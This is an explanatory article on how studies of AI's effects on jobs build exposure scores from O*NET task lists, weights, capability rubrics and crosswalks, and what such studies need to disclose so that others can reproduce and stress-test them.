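# Reporting standards for studies of AI's effects on jobs and the economy

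## What these studies estimate and what it means to check one

Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, economists and AI researchers have published many studies of AI's effects on jobs, pay and output, but they use no common method. Some researchers ask which work current AI systems could speed up, while others search payrolls and surveys for changes that have already happened. Public discussion often combines these separate questions into one indicator, as IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* argues, so it helps to sort the studies before asking how to check them.

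The most widely reused studies produce exposure scores. A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do, or could speed up by some stated amount, and a high score does not mean that the job will disappear. In *GPTs are GPTs*, published in Science in 2024, Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues scored tasks across the US economy by whether a language model could halve the time each one takes. Other researchers record observed use, meaning what people do with AI tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts millions of Claude conversations by work task in its Economic Index, and *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) uses that index to examine which kinds of task people use AI for. In workplace experiments, researchers give an AI tool to some workers at random and withhold it from the rest. Manning's *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* cites one in which software developers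 using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a task in 55.8% less time.

Other studies compare employment and pay. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) matched exposure scores to records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment fell more for young workers in highly exposed occupations. Economy-wide projections extrapolate furthest from the data. Korinek and Suh (2024), for example, put an assumed rise in the share of automatable work into a growth model to project how the share of income that goes to workers would change.

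These results are not interchangeable, though people quote them as if they were. The occupational scores from *GPTs are GPTs* are "not a record of workers completing tasks with AI", as *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) puts it. One company's logs do record use, but they miss everyone who uses something else. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) give the example of legal professionals who rely on specialized services. They also point out that the measure Anthropic's researchers built from Claude conversations counts a task as used only if the *GPTs are GPTs* scores had already marked it as feasible. A task marked infeasible would show zero use even if people used Claude for it every day, so agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems.

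Experiments give the clearest evidence of cause, but only for narrow sets of tasks. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the experimental literature and reports productivity gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. Over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Multiplying such a gain by the size of the workforce does not give a reliable forecast. *Position* (Lee, 2026) notes that these local estimates are credible but offer little guidance on how AI will spread through an economy.

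### The chain from tasks to totals

Exposure scores, most employment comparisons and some projections follow the same steps. Researchers list the tasks that make up each occupation, judge what AI can do with each task, add up the judgments to get a score for each occupation, and link those scores to employment or output. An outsider needs different information to check each step.

The list usually comes from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 pairings of an occupation with a task. A market research analyst, for instance, collects data, runs statistical analyses, writes reports and presents to clients. The database also groups tasks under broader work activities and includes workers' survey answers about how often they do each task and under what conditions, such as how much face-to-face discussion the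 job involves. O*NET comes out in numbered versions, so if a paper names only "O*NET", readers can't tell which list it used. At this link, a paper needs to disclose its task taxonomy, meaning the published list and its version.

Researchers should disclose two things when they judge the tasks. The capability assumption states what they take AI to be able to do, how well and how fast, and as of what date. The tool list states which models, software and connections they assume workers have. Both are needed because the same model may be useless for updating a customer's file until somebody connects it to the company's database. In an experiment, the tool list describes the treatment, and the result applies only to those tools. Dates matter because AI capabilities change. Mouchel and colleagues note that researchers were still using the 2023 scores in employment analysis in 2026, when AI systems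 could already browse the web and work in office software by themselves.

Adding up is ordinary arithmetic. Mouchel and colleagues write the score of occupation $k$ as

$$\varepsilon_k = \sum_i \pi_{k,i}\,\beta_{k,i}$$

where $\pi_{k,i}$ is the share of working time that goes to task $i$ and $\beta_{k,i}$ is that task's score. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could halve the time it takes, ½ if that would need further software or image-reading abilities, and 0 otherwise.

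A hypothetical claims clerk at an insurance company spends 45% of her time drafting letters (score 1), 35% updating the company's claims system (score ½, because nobody has connected the AI to it) and 20% visiting policyholders (score 0). Her occupation scores 0.45 + 0.175 = 0.625. The ½ is a convention. The occupation would score 0.45 with no credit for speed-ups that depend on unbuilt software, and 0.80 with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues call this weight a choice that no data can settle.

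Data and code matter at every link, but most of all from here on, where researchers weight the tasks, match occupation codes to employment records and drop whatever fails to match. Readers rarely see these steps, and reconstruction tends to fail there. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to recompute the results of 64 psychology articles. Teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the finished datasets and 28.4% from the raw data. This evidence comes from psychology, but there is no obvious reason why merging payroll files with task scores should be easier to reconstruct.

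Sensitivity analysis tests how far a result moves when an assumption or input changes. It is the last step in the chain, and it can test a choice made at any earlier step. Researchers change that choice, run everything again, and report the new total beside the old one.

### Linking scores to jobs

Researchers often use a difference-in-differences comparison to get from exposure scores to effects on employment. They take the change in employment in the exposed group, subtract the change over the same period in a group that AI should barely affect, and attribute the remainder to AI. Suppose a study covers the four occupations below and calls an occupation exposed if it scores above 0.5, with half credit for tasks that need extra software. Claims clerks and copywriters are then the exposed group. Their combined employment falls from 200,000 to 188,000, or 6%, while that of electricians and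 care aides falls from 200,000 to 196,000, or 2%. The estimated effect of AI is a loss of 4 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if employment in the two groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI, which nobody can observe.

| Occupation (invented) | Score, half credit | Score, no credit | Jobs before | Jobs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims clerks | 0.625 | 0.45 | 100,000 | 91,000 |
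| Copywriters | 0.80 | 0.70 | 100,000 | 97,000 |
| Electricians | 0.05 | 0.00 | 100,000 | 98,000 |
| Care aides | 0.10 | 0.05 | 100,000 | 98,000 |

Most of the substantive disputes are about that assumption. A Brookings review of early research on AI and the labor market lists other ways exposed occupations differ from the rest. Firms over-hired for some of them during the pandemic, and they also differ in how well they suit remote work, how exposed they are to tariffs and how much they rely on immigrant workers. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job postings declined more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT was public, which fits rising interest rates better than AI. According to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, the February 2026 version of the ADP study acknowledges that declines before 2024 probably reflect wider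 economic conditions.

By contrast, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) used the Current Population Survey, a public household survey, and found that unemployment rose less for workers in more exposed occupations. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, since one tracks employment and the other unemployment, and the survey is too small to split narrow age groups by exposure as the ADP records allow. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's broad conclusion held when they repeated their analysis with several exposure measures.

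### Three ways to check a result

Checking can mean several things, and researchers have used the words for them loosely. The nonprofit Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) admits that some of the center's own "reproducibility projects" in fact collected new data. The center has now settled on these definitions, which apply from here on:

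- A result is reproducible if the same data and the same analysis give it again.
- It is robust if it survives other justifiable analyses of the same data.
- It is replicable if it appears again in independent data.

The invented study shows how a result can be reproducible without being robust. An outsider runs the posted code on the posted data and gets the same loss of 4 points, so the result is reproducible. A second outsider uses the same employment data but gives no credit for tasks that need extra software. The exposure score for claims clerks drops to 0.45, which moves them out of the exposed group. That group now contains only copywriters, whose employment fell 3%, while employment in the other three occupations together fell 4.3%, from 300,000 jobs to 287,000. Exposed occupations now appear to have done 1.3 points better than the rest. The code has no mistakes and both settings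 are defensible, so the finding isn't robust. Testing whether it is replicable would require fresh records, perhaps from another country or from later years.

The example has only four occupations, so it exaggerates the effect of one reclassification. Real indices have hundreds of occupations and still change a lot. When Mouchel and colleagues applied the same change of credit to the *GPTs are GPTs* scores, the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 36.2 million at half credit to 5.5 million at no credit.

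Social scientists have begun to measure how often results survive reanalysis. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) sampled 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and, for each, had at least five analysts independently reanalyze the original data behind one claim. Summarizing this and related work in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report that about a third of reanalyses closely match the original result and about half of published claims show the same pattern in new data. They add that reproducibility, robustness and replicability are partly independent, so knowing that a result reproduces is little help in predicting whether it will replicate.

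### Why outsiders need to check, and what rules exist

The OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all use task-based exposure frameworks to describe which workers AI may affect. These estimates may lead workers to reconsider their training and governments to move public money between sectors, so IZA World of Labor recommends that researchers publish the range of plausible estimates instead of a single number.

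Equitable Growth is harsher and calls the scores conjecture. They depend on every assumption used to produce them, including which AI model did the rating, and in its view nobody can yet compare them with evidence. That last claim seems too strong, because Mouchel and colleagues compared the *GPTs are GPTs* scores with Claude use by occupation and found a correlation of 0.64. But their comparison relies on a usage measure built partly from those same scores, so Equitable Growth's concern remains.

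Nor do researchers agree on what they should be measuring. Brookings finds no consensus on measures of exposure or use, or on how to measure adoption. Several clerical occupations rank low on current use and high on exposure, and the exposure measures disagree among themselves. Its review closes with four principles for future research:

- Researchers should study more than the demand for labor, taking in labor supply, productivity and the transition between jobs, and should consider explanations other than AI.
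- They should make their taxonomies, classifications and exposure measures public and easy for others to reuse.
- They should express findings in a form that policymakers can use, or be transparent enough for others to do the translating.
- They should be explicit about which historical episodes they think are a useful guide.

The principle on public measures comes closest to a disclosure rule, but it is advice about sharing and does not list what a paper must state.

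As of December 2026, no journal, funder or agency appears to have adopted a reporting standard written specifically for studies of AI and work. In May, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) proposed in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that exposure scores should rest on outside evidence, that others should be able to inspect the reasoning behind them, and that researchers should revalidate them periodically. Part of their case was that judges preferred ratings made with retrieved news and research to ratings made without them, though the five human judges were the authors and members of their research group. In a more cautious November paper, they found that supplying such evidence, along with workplace descriptions and a reasoning protocol, mainly shifted the level of the scores and did little for the ranking of tasks. Their November recommendations are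 simpler and probably easier to adopt: researchers should state their choices, report the numbers under the alternatives, and re-estimate as AI systems change.

Two existing sets of guidelines partly cover these studies. Kelly and colleagues offer 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign whether people have access to AI, including workplace experiments. They ask researchers to keep the same model version throughout a study, and they define levels of transparency, from disclosing what was done, to sharing the materials, to having an independent party verify them. Their guidelines don't cover exposure scores, which involve no randomized trial. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, presents GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist. A panel of experts voted on the items, keeping only those that more than two-thirds supported.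 The checklist applies whenever a language model rates tasks, and its items include the exact model version, the exact prompts and any human validation of the output. It has no item for the task list or for what the researchers assumed AI could do. Comparison with other models fell short of the two-thirds threshold and is only an optional item.

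## Describing the work: task lists, weights and matching tables

Before rating any tasks, researchers pick a version of the task list, choose whether to score tasks or something broader, drop entries with missing data, decide how to handle new tasks and give each remaining task a weight. After scoring, many convert the scores to the occupation codes of another country or year. Any of these choices can change an occupation's score even when AI and the job stay the same, so a paper has to state them all.

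### Name and version

O\*NET releases a new version about four times a year. Its *What's New?* page (2026) lists releases in December 2025 and in February, May and August 2026. The length of the task list varies between versions, with 19,281 rows in the *Task Statements* file for version 28.2, 18,796 for version 30.3 and 18,838 for version 31.0, the August 2026 release.

A rule change probably explains most of the drop. A task stays on an occupation's list only if enough surveyed workers call it relevant to their job. According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, the cut-off was 10% until version 29.0 raised it to 25%. The change affected the 80 occupations whose ratings the program had just updated, plus 466 tasks in 228 others. A higher cut-off can change an occupation's score. For example, a hypothetical occupation with 20 tasks, nine of which AI can speed up, scores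 45%. If the new cut-off removes two tasks that AI can't help with, the score rises to nine out of 18, or 50%.

Version 25.1 of O\*NET moved the whole database to new occupation codes, added 62 occupations, and changed the code, title or description of 345. Version 30.3 renamed files and columns, so scripts written for 30.2 may stop running. Two papers that both use O\*NET can therefore rate different task lists. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used the 19,265 tasks in version 27.2, while *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) used version 30.2, which has 469 fewer tasks.

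An O*NET version number doesn't show how old the task ratings are. Each main yearly release from 25.0 to 30.0 updated the ratings for between 78 and 100 occupations, and at that pace updating them all would take about a decade. Version 31.0 had new ratings for 205 occupations, according to the O*NET release notes. Every task lists the date of its last update, so researchers can report the range of dates in their data.

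The choice of version may matter less in practice than all this suggests. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) rated every task on two scales, one for whether the worker produces something or judges it, and one for whether AI could do the task. Gan calculated occupation scores from version 26.1, published in November 2021, and again from version 30.3. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.996 on the first scale and 0.998 on the second, so a pattern across hundreds of occupations should hold when the version changes. An individual job near a cut-off may still be classified differently, and outsiders can't reproduce the scores without the version number.

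### Level, missing tasks and new tasks

Researchers can rate O\*NET's broader work activities instead of its tasks. This saves a lot of labor, since version 27.2 had 2,087 activities, about a ninth of the number of tasks, but it groups unlike jobs together. For example, the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks across a counter and an online merchant who e-mails order confirmations.

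The human raters for *GPTs are GPTs* scored every activity but only some of the tasks, and mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation. The human and machine scores therefore rest partly on different units. Eloundou and colleagues disclose this; otherwise, readers could attribute all the disagreement between the scores to the raters.

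Occupations also drop out of studies, often without comment. O\*NET has 1,016 occupation titles, but only 923 have task lists, and its *Task Ratings* file covers 911. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had all the data they needed for 876, and for only 858 in one comparison. These losses are modest, but they may not be random, because new or hard-to-survey occupations are more likely to lack data. Besides counting the missing occupations, researchers should report the share of employment lost and say whether those occupations resemble the rest. Some work is never listed separately. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, point out that O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, whose labor AI systems depend on and whose jobs US companies often move abroad.

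O*NET lists new tasks in a separate file, *Emerging Tasks*, which has 338 rows, each marked as new or as a revision of an old task. The O*NET documentation describes them as proposals for future data collection. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) explains that some of the suggestions come from workers, who can write in tasks missing from the survey. For version 29.3, the program used AI and subject experts to identify drone-related tasks for 55 occupations.

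A study that uses only the main list leaves out emerging tasks. This is defensible for a snapshot, but much less so for a study that follows an occupation as AI spreads, because a fixed list will include tasks that AI speeds up but none that it creates. The emerging tasks file has no importance or frequency ratings, so researchers who add these tasks must invent a weight for each one and report it.

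### Weights

O\*NET's surveys ask workers how important, relevant and frequent each task is, but not how long it takes. Researchers who want each task's share of working time have to estimate it, and many have used other measures instead. *GPTs are GPTs* gives O\*NET's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental tasks. Core tasks are those that at least 67% of workers call relevant and that workers rate on average at 3 or more out of 5 for importance. Supplemental tasks miss one or both thresholds.

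An invented veterinary nurse shows what is at stake:

| Task | Share of time | Type | Can AI help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating and restraining animals | 60% | Core | No |
| Writing up case notes | 20% | Core | Yes |
| Answering owners' emails | 10% | Supplemental | Yes |
| Ordering supplies | 10% | Supplemental | Yes |

AI can help with three of the nurse's four tasks, so her exposure is 75% with equal weights. If core tasks count double, it is four points out of six, or 67%. Weighted by time, it is 40%. A study that counts jobs above 50% as exposed would include the nurse under equal or core weights but not under time weights, even though the tasks and the judgments about AI are the same.

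The weights can change within one paper. *GPTs are GPTs* gives core tasks double weight in its occupation scores but weights all tasks equally in its chart of exposure across the economy. The paper states the weighting in both places, so an outsider can reproduce the chart. It also reports that weighting tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings did not significantly change the findings, though it acknowledges that ignoring importance gives some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

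### What time shares do to the scores

Time spent is the natural weight if the question is how much of a worker's day AI could affect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated it for nearly all US occupations from how many times a day a worker does task $t$ ($f_t$) and how long one instance takes ($w_t$). They took $f_t$ from O\*NET's frequency survey, but no public dataset records $w_t$.

When they asked a language model for durations directly, the answers implied longer hours than people work. So they asked GPT-5.2 only which of two tasks takes longer, for every pair of tasks in an occupation, and turned the answers into a ranking. A solver then found durations that respect the ranking and fill a seven-hour day:

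$$\sum_t f_t\, w_t = 7$$

Time weights lowered exposure for most occupations and raised it for those already at the top. Eleven of the 25 most exposed occupations dropped out of the top 25, and nine of those were clerical or customer service jobs. Their replacements included actuaries, economists, statisticians and computer programmers.

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of time exposed |
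|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 80% | 68% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |

Massage therapists have several exposed tasks, such as keeping treatment records, that take up little of their day, while actuaries have a few, such as analyzing statistical information, that take up most of theirs. The change in the top 25 matters outside research because the press and a US Senate committee's minority staff have used lists of the most exposed jobs. The old top 25 here was reconstructed with an updated version of the rubric, so it is close but not identical to the published list.

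The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages. In 64% of occupations, the solver could not satisfy the whole ranking, and the researchers had to drop some constraints. They checked the rankings with 52 workers in five occupations and found that the method agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical individual worker did. But this check tests only which tasks take longer, and no one has timed actuaries' work to confirm the 89% figure. The paper also acknowledges that working patterns vary within an occupation.

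This appears to conflict with Gan, who found that equal, importance and frequency weights gave essentially the same occupation scores, but none of those weights measures time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the core label explains only 1.3% of the variation in their time estimates, and that frequency alone is nearly unrelated to them. Testing every weight O\*NET offers can therefore reveal little about how weighting by time would change a study's results.

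The importance of task weights depends on what a paper reports. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reran an analysis of which skills are associated with exposure and found that using time weights left the ranking of skills essentially unchanged. Showing the weights is much more important in a paper that names the most exposed jobs than in one that reports a broad correlation.

### 47% or 9%

An older dispute was about which unit to rate. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at risk of computerization. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016) describe the method in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*. Frey and Osborne labeled 70 of 702 occupations by hand as automatable or not, a step they admitted was subjective. A classifier then estimated the probability that each of the others was automatable, based on nine O\*NET traits such as finger dexterity, originality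 and persuasion.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, estimated that 9% of jobs were automatable. They argued that occupations labelled high-risk often contain many tasks that are hard to automate, and that people with the same job title do different things. The World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016) describes the alternative to rating whole occupations as counting the tasks that workers perform in their individual jobs.

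If a classifier rates bookkeeping as almost certain to be automated, an occupation-based count would classify all of a hypothetical 100 bookkeepers as at risk. If a survey showed that 85 of them also advise clients or train staff, which software at the time could not do, a worker-by-worker count would classify only 15 as at risk.

The 47% figure is for the United States, while the 9% figure is the average of 21 OECD countries. This difference in coverage doesn't explain the whole gap, because the figures for those countries ranged only from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. Rating tasks instead of whole occupations doesn't fully explain it either. A later OECD paper also rated tasks and found that 14% of jobs in 32 countries had a 70% or higher chance of automation and another 32% had a chance between 50% and 70%, according to a press article on the Center for Jobs website. With a 50% threshold,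 that paper's figure would be 46%, close to Frey and Osborne's 47%.

Brandes and Wattenhofer instead worked backwards from the original method's results, which gave a probability of automation for each occupation but not for its tasks. An 87% probability could mean that every task is 87% automatable, or that 87% of the work is fully automatable and the rest is not. Using the same time-weighted sum that gives an exposure score, they looked for task probabilities that add up to the occupation's probability. They also required tasks that O\*NET lists as similar to have similar probabilities across occupations.

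Most tasks scored close to 0 or 1, which made the results easy to challenge. Judges had an overall probability of 40%, which implied that a machine could write decisions on cases but not sentence defendants, and any lawyer could explain what was wrong with that claim.

Next, Brandes and Wattenhofer left out each occupation in turn and predicted its probability from similar tasks in other jobs. For more than half of the occupations, the prediction was within 20 percentage points of Frey and Osborne's figure. Compensation and benefits managers fell from 96% to 9.1%, while first-line supervisors of production workers rose from 1.6% to 83%. Brandes and Wattenhofer preferred their own figure for the managers and thought the truth for the supervisors lay in between. A test like this can find ratings that contradict each other but can't show which is right, and it works only if the original researchers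 released a figure for every occupation.

### Crosswalks

Other researchers soon applied Frey and Osborne's US probabilities to Finland, Norway and Germany by matching each O\*NET occupation to its local equivalent. About a third of jobs in Finland and Norway were rated at risk. Each occupation kept its US probability, so this share is lower than the US one because the mix of jobs is different.

A crosswalk is a table that matches occupation codes in one classification to those in another. One-to-one matches cause little trouble, but matching is harder when a foreign code covers several US occupations. Suppose one Danish code combines a US occupation that scores 0.80 and has 30,000 US workers with another that scores 0.20 and has 90,000. The simple average is 0.50, while the average weighted by US employment is 0.35. Weighting by Danish employment would be better, but Denmark doesn't count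 the two groups separately. A researcher could also drop the code, but the study would then leave out those workers.

Lund and colleagues describe how converting US occupation codes limited two recent studies. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used the *GPTs are GPTs* scores to choose which occupations to follow in a study of chatbot adoption. They had to convert US codes to the international classification and kept only occupations with a clean match, so their findings don't cover Danish jobs that don't line up with American ones. In Britain, Serôdio (2026) used the same scores as one of four exposure measures in an analysis of employment, wages and hours. Converting the scores to British codes added the assumption that a British job contains the same tasks as its American counterpart, and the results depend partly on that assumption. Readers need to know whether a study dropped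 occupations or assumed they were equivalent, and how many workers this affected.

Studies of a single country also need crosswalks when occupation codes change, and Gan's handling of this is a good model. To follow US employment from 2012 to 2025, Gan linked the 2010 codes to the 2018 ones, and reports 661 one-to-one matches and eight mergers of two old codes into one. Excluding the mergers left the results essentially unchanged. The linking dropped 30 white-collar occupations, which made up 4.4% of white-collar employment, and their average scores were close to those of the occupations that stayed.

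### Where a list of tasks falls short

A study can fully disclose its task list and still leave out parts of the job. Eloundou and colleagues warn that some skills needed to do a job well may never appear on such a list, and that some tasks depend on others being finished first. A veterinary nurse can't write up her notes until she has examined the dog, so writing them faster may not let the clinic see more animals. They add that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the task breakdown does not validly represent most work. Lund and colleagues make a similar case about judgment, trust and relationships, which raters find hard to score outside a particular workplace.

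The argument for using tasks is still strong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite the 2003 work of David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane on the US shift away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998. That shift happened overwhelmingly within occupations, so a study of job titles alone would have missed most of it. Researchers probably need task lists for questions like this, but they can say which occupations they think the list describes badly and check whether their findings depend on those occupations.

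### A model disclosure

The following paragraph is for an invented study that applies exposure scores to Danish employment records. Its results and matching figures are made up.

> We scored tasks from O\*NET 30.2 (February 2026), not work activities, and showed raters each task with its occupation title. Of the 923 occupations with task lists, we excluded 47 that lack time-share estimates; they hold 2% of US employment and are mostly technical jobs. We weighted tasks by estimated time spent, and our data file lists the source and version of the estimates. Under time weights, 24% of Danish employees work in occupations with exposure above 50%, compared with 31% under equal weights. We left out O\*NET's emerging tasks because they have no ratings. We converted the scores to Danish codes with a published crosswalk and deposited the crosswalk with our changes marked. Of the 876 remaining US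 occupations, 640 matched one-to-one and 170 merged into broader Danish codes, which we scored using averages weighted by US employment. We excluded the other 66, which had no match. The matched codes cover 86% of Danish employees. We think the task list describes supervisors and care workers poorly, but our main result holds when we exclude them.

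## Stating what AI is assumed to do and with which tools

After listing the tasks, researchers judge what AI can do with each one, based on assumptions about how capable the AI is and which tools it has. Eloundou and colleagues spelled out much of both in the rubric their raters followed for *GPTs are GPTs*. Anyone who reuses their scores also adopts their assumptions.

### The rubric in *GPTs are GPTs*

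Raters had to imagine the most powerful language model from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. This model reads and writes text, works with up to 2,000 words of context, and knows nothing about the past year unless the user supplies it. The worker has average skill for the job, a laptop with its usual accessories and any software or hardware that the task mentions, but no other physical tools. Raters then chose a label for each task:

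- E0 means no exposure. A chat window with the model can't halve the time the task takes at equal quality. Tasks that need a lot of human contact, such as in-person demonstrations, also go here.
- E1 means direct exposure. The chat window alone can halve the time. Typical cases are drafting text or code, translating, and summarizing documents of medium length.
- E2 means exposure with added software. The chat window isn't enough, but the rater can easily imagine software built on the model that would be, such as a program that looks up current facts or searches a company's files.

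Another label, E3, covered tasks that need the AI to read or create images, but Eloundou and colleagues merged it with E2 in all their analyses. They considered quality equal if the recipient of the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. They call the halving threshold somewhat arbitrary. They set it high partly because they guessed that real time savings would fall short of the raters' estimates.

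The rubric summary in the paper's main text defines E0 as tasks with little or no time saved, which leaves a task with a 30% saving without a label. The full version in the appendix assigns E0 to any task with less than half the time saved. Researchers who reuse the rubric should copy the full version and say so.

E2 is a broad category. The rubric's examples include negotiating contracts, since each side could write up its position and let the model settle the dispute, although many people would first have to accept the new method. Prescribing allergy medication is also E2, even though a doctor still makes the final decision.

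### Three totals

Eloundou and colleagues turn the labels into three scores for each occupation. Here $E1$ and $E2$ stand for the shares of the occupation's tasks with those labels:

$$\alpha = E1 \qquad \beta = E1 + 0.5\,E2 \qquad \zeta = E1 + E2$$

They treat $\alpha$ as a lower bound and $\zeta$ as an upper bound, and use $\beta$ unless they say otherwise. An invented rental agent with ten equally weighted tasks shows how far apart the scores can be:

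| Label | The agent's tasks |
|---|---|
| E1 | Writing listings; drafting letters to tenants |
| E2 | Summarizing long leases; checking current rents online; captioning photos of apartments; searching the agency's repair records |
| E0 | Showing apartments; inspecting for damage; handing over keys; calming disputes between neighbors |

The agent scores 0.2 for the chat window alone, 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 with half credit for added software, and 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 with full credit. Only the last score would exceed a cut-off of 0.5.

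The totals for the whole US task list spread just as widely:

| Average score across all tasks | Human raters | GPT-4 as rater |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window alone ($\alpha$) | 15% | 14% |
| Half credit for added software ($\beta$) | 31% | 35% |
| Full credit for added software ($\zeta$) | 47% | 56% |

The paper's abstract reports these results as about 15% of tasks with a model alone and between 47% and 56% with added software. The range from 47% to 56% reflects the difference between the human raters' and GPT-4's ratings, not uncertainty about the software. The much larger increase from 15% comes entirely from the tools, and most of the bottom row's figure depends on software that raters only had to imagine. A study has to publish its tool list because the workers, the tasks and the underlying model are the same in the top and bottom rows.

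The result looks even more sensitive when measured in jobs. In the 2024 Science version, Eloundou and colleagues estimate that a model with a simple interface could affect over half the tasks in 1.8% of jobs. The share rises to just over 46% when they allow for current and likely future software. The 2023 preprint, using human ratings, gave 3% and up to 49% of workers, so a citation should identify the version. The best-known figures, which use half credit, are that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half.

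### What a capability assumption must state

A reader needs to know the following before a statement such as "AI can do 40% of this job" means anything:

- which model the researchers had in mind, and on what date
- how much time AI must save for a task to count, for example 50% or 25%
- how good the result must be, and who decides
- whether a person checks or corrects the output, and whether that time counts
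- what the AI may cost
- whether the score describes AI on the stated date or forecasts later AI

"The most powerful OpenAI model" fails the first requirement. The phrase refers to a different model every few months, so a rater who follows the same instructions today rates a different model. Even in 2023, it was unclear which model the phrase meant. Eloundou and colleagues tie the rubric to the models then available through ChatGPT, which belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, but add in a footnote that they were strongly motivated by what they had seen of GPT-4.

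The quality standard can change a result by more than a factor of two. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had 41 language models attempt realistic examples of more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks. They included only tasks where GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time, and left out purely physical work. People with experience of the job then judged whether a manager would accept each response without edits. The same responses succeeded 60% of the time if the work only had to be sufficient, 49.7% if it had to match an average worker's, and 27% if it had to be better than average.

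Including the time people spend reviewing AI output can change whether a task meets the time threshold. Suppose the rental agent takes 60 minutes to write an inspection report. AI drafts one in 5 minutes, and she spends 30 minutes checking it against her notes. She saves 25 minutes, or 42%, so the task counts as exposed at a 25% threshold but not at a 50% threshold. If researchers leave out the checking, the saving is 92% and the task counts as exposed at both thresholds.

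The rubric in *GPTs are GPTs* has no cost test, which is a problem for studies of robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform, mostly in limited settings, physical tasks that make up 34% of US working hours. But robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Software costs can matter too when an AI agent works for hours on one project. A reported price also needs a date and a model setting. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a faster mode of the same model at twice the standard price.

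Studies should report forecasts separately from measurements, as Mertens and colleagues do. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, they found that the success rate of leading models rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Extending the trend to 2030 gives 88–97% across tasks of different lengths. They say this forecast assumes no slowdown and should be read as an upper bound.

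### How scores age

Lund and colleagues chart a sample of studies from 2024 to 2026 in which academics, research organizations, companies and governments build on the 2023 scores. The chart plots each study on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. GPT-4 is at 126 on the index, and the best models were about 26% higher by the time of the paper. Every study is plotted at GPT-4's level, whatever its publication date, so the gap between the AI assumed in the scores and the AI in use widens each year.

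The gap has grown since. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, gives an index score of about 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. That is 38% above GPT-4. Cohere's *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026), a short version of the paper by Lund and colleagues, misreports the 26% as a gap of roughly 26 percentage points, although the index does not measure a share. Neither percentage shows how many more tasks would now count as exposed.

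Ordinary chat assistants can now read long leases, look up current rents and describe photos, so a rater applying the 2023 definitions in late 2026 would move those three of the rental agent's tasks from E2 to E1. Searching the agency's repair records would stay at E2 until somebody connects the assistant to them. Her score rises from 0.2 to 0.5 with no credit for E2 tasks. With half credit it rises from 0.4 to 0.55, crossing the 0.5 line although her job is the same. With full credit it stays at 0.6, because raters in 2023 had already imagined the software that has since become available.

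Across the economy, too, a chatbot alone may now save substantial time in about as many occupations as a chatbot plus imagined software was judged to in 2023, though the methods are too different for an exact comparison. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, simulated workers using a chatbot and had the simulation list the steps of each task, the usual time per step and the time saved. They estimate that current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 46.6% of US occupations. In 2023, human raters put 2.3% of occupations at that level with a chat window alone and 47.3% with added software.

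The full-credit score will also eventually go out of date, because the rubric put nearly all physical work in E0. Anthropic now estimates that language models or robots can do about 80% of job tasks, measured by working time.

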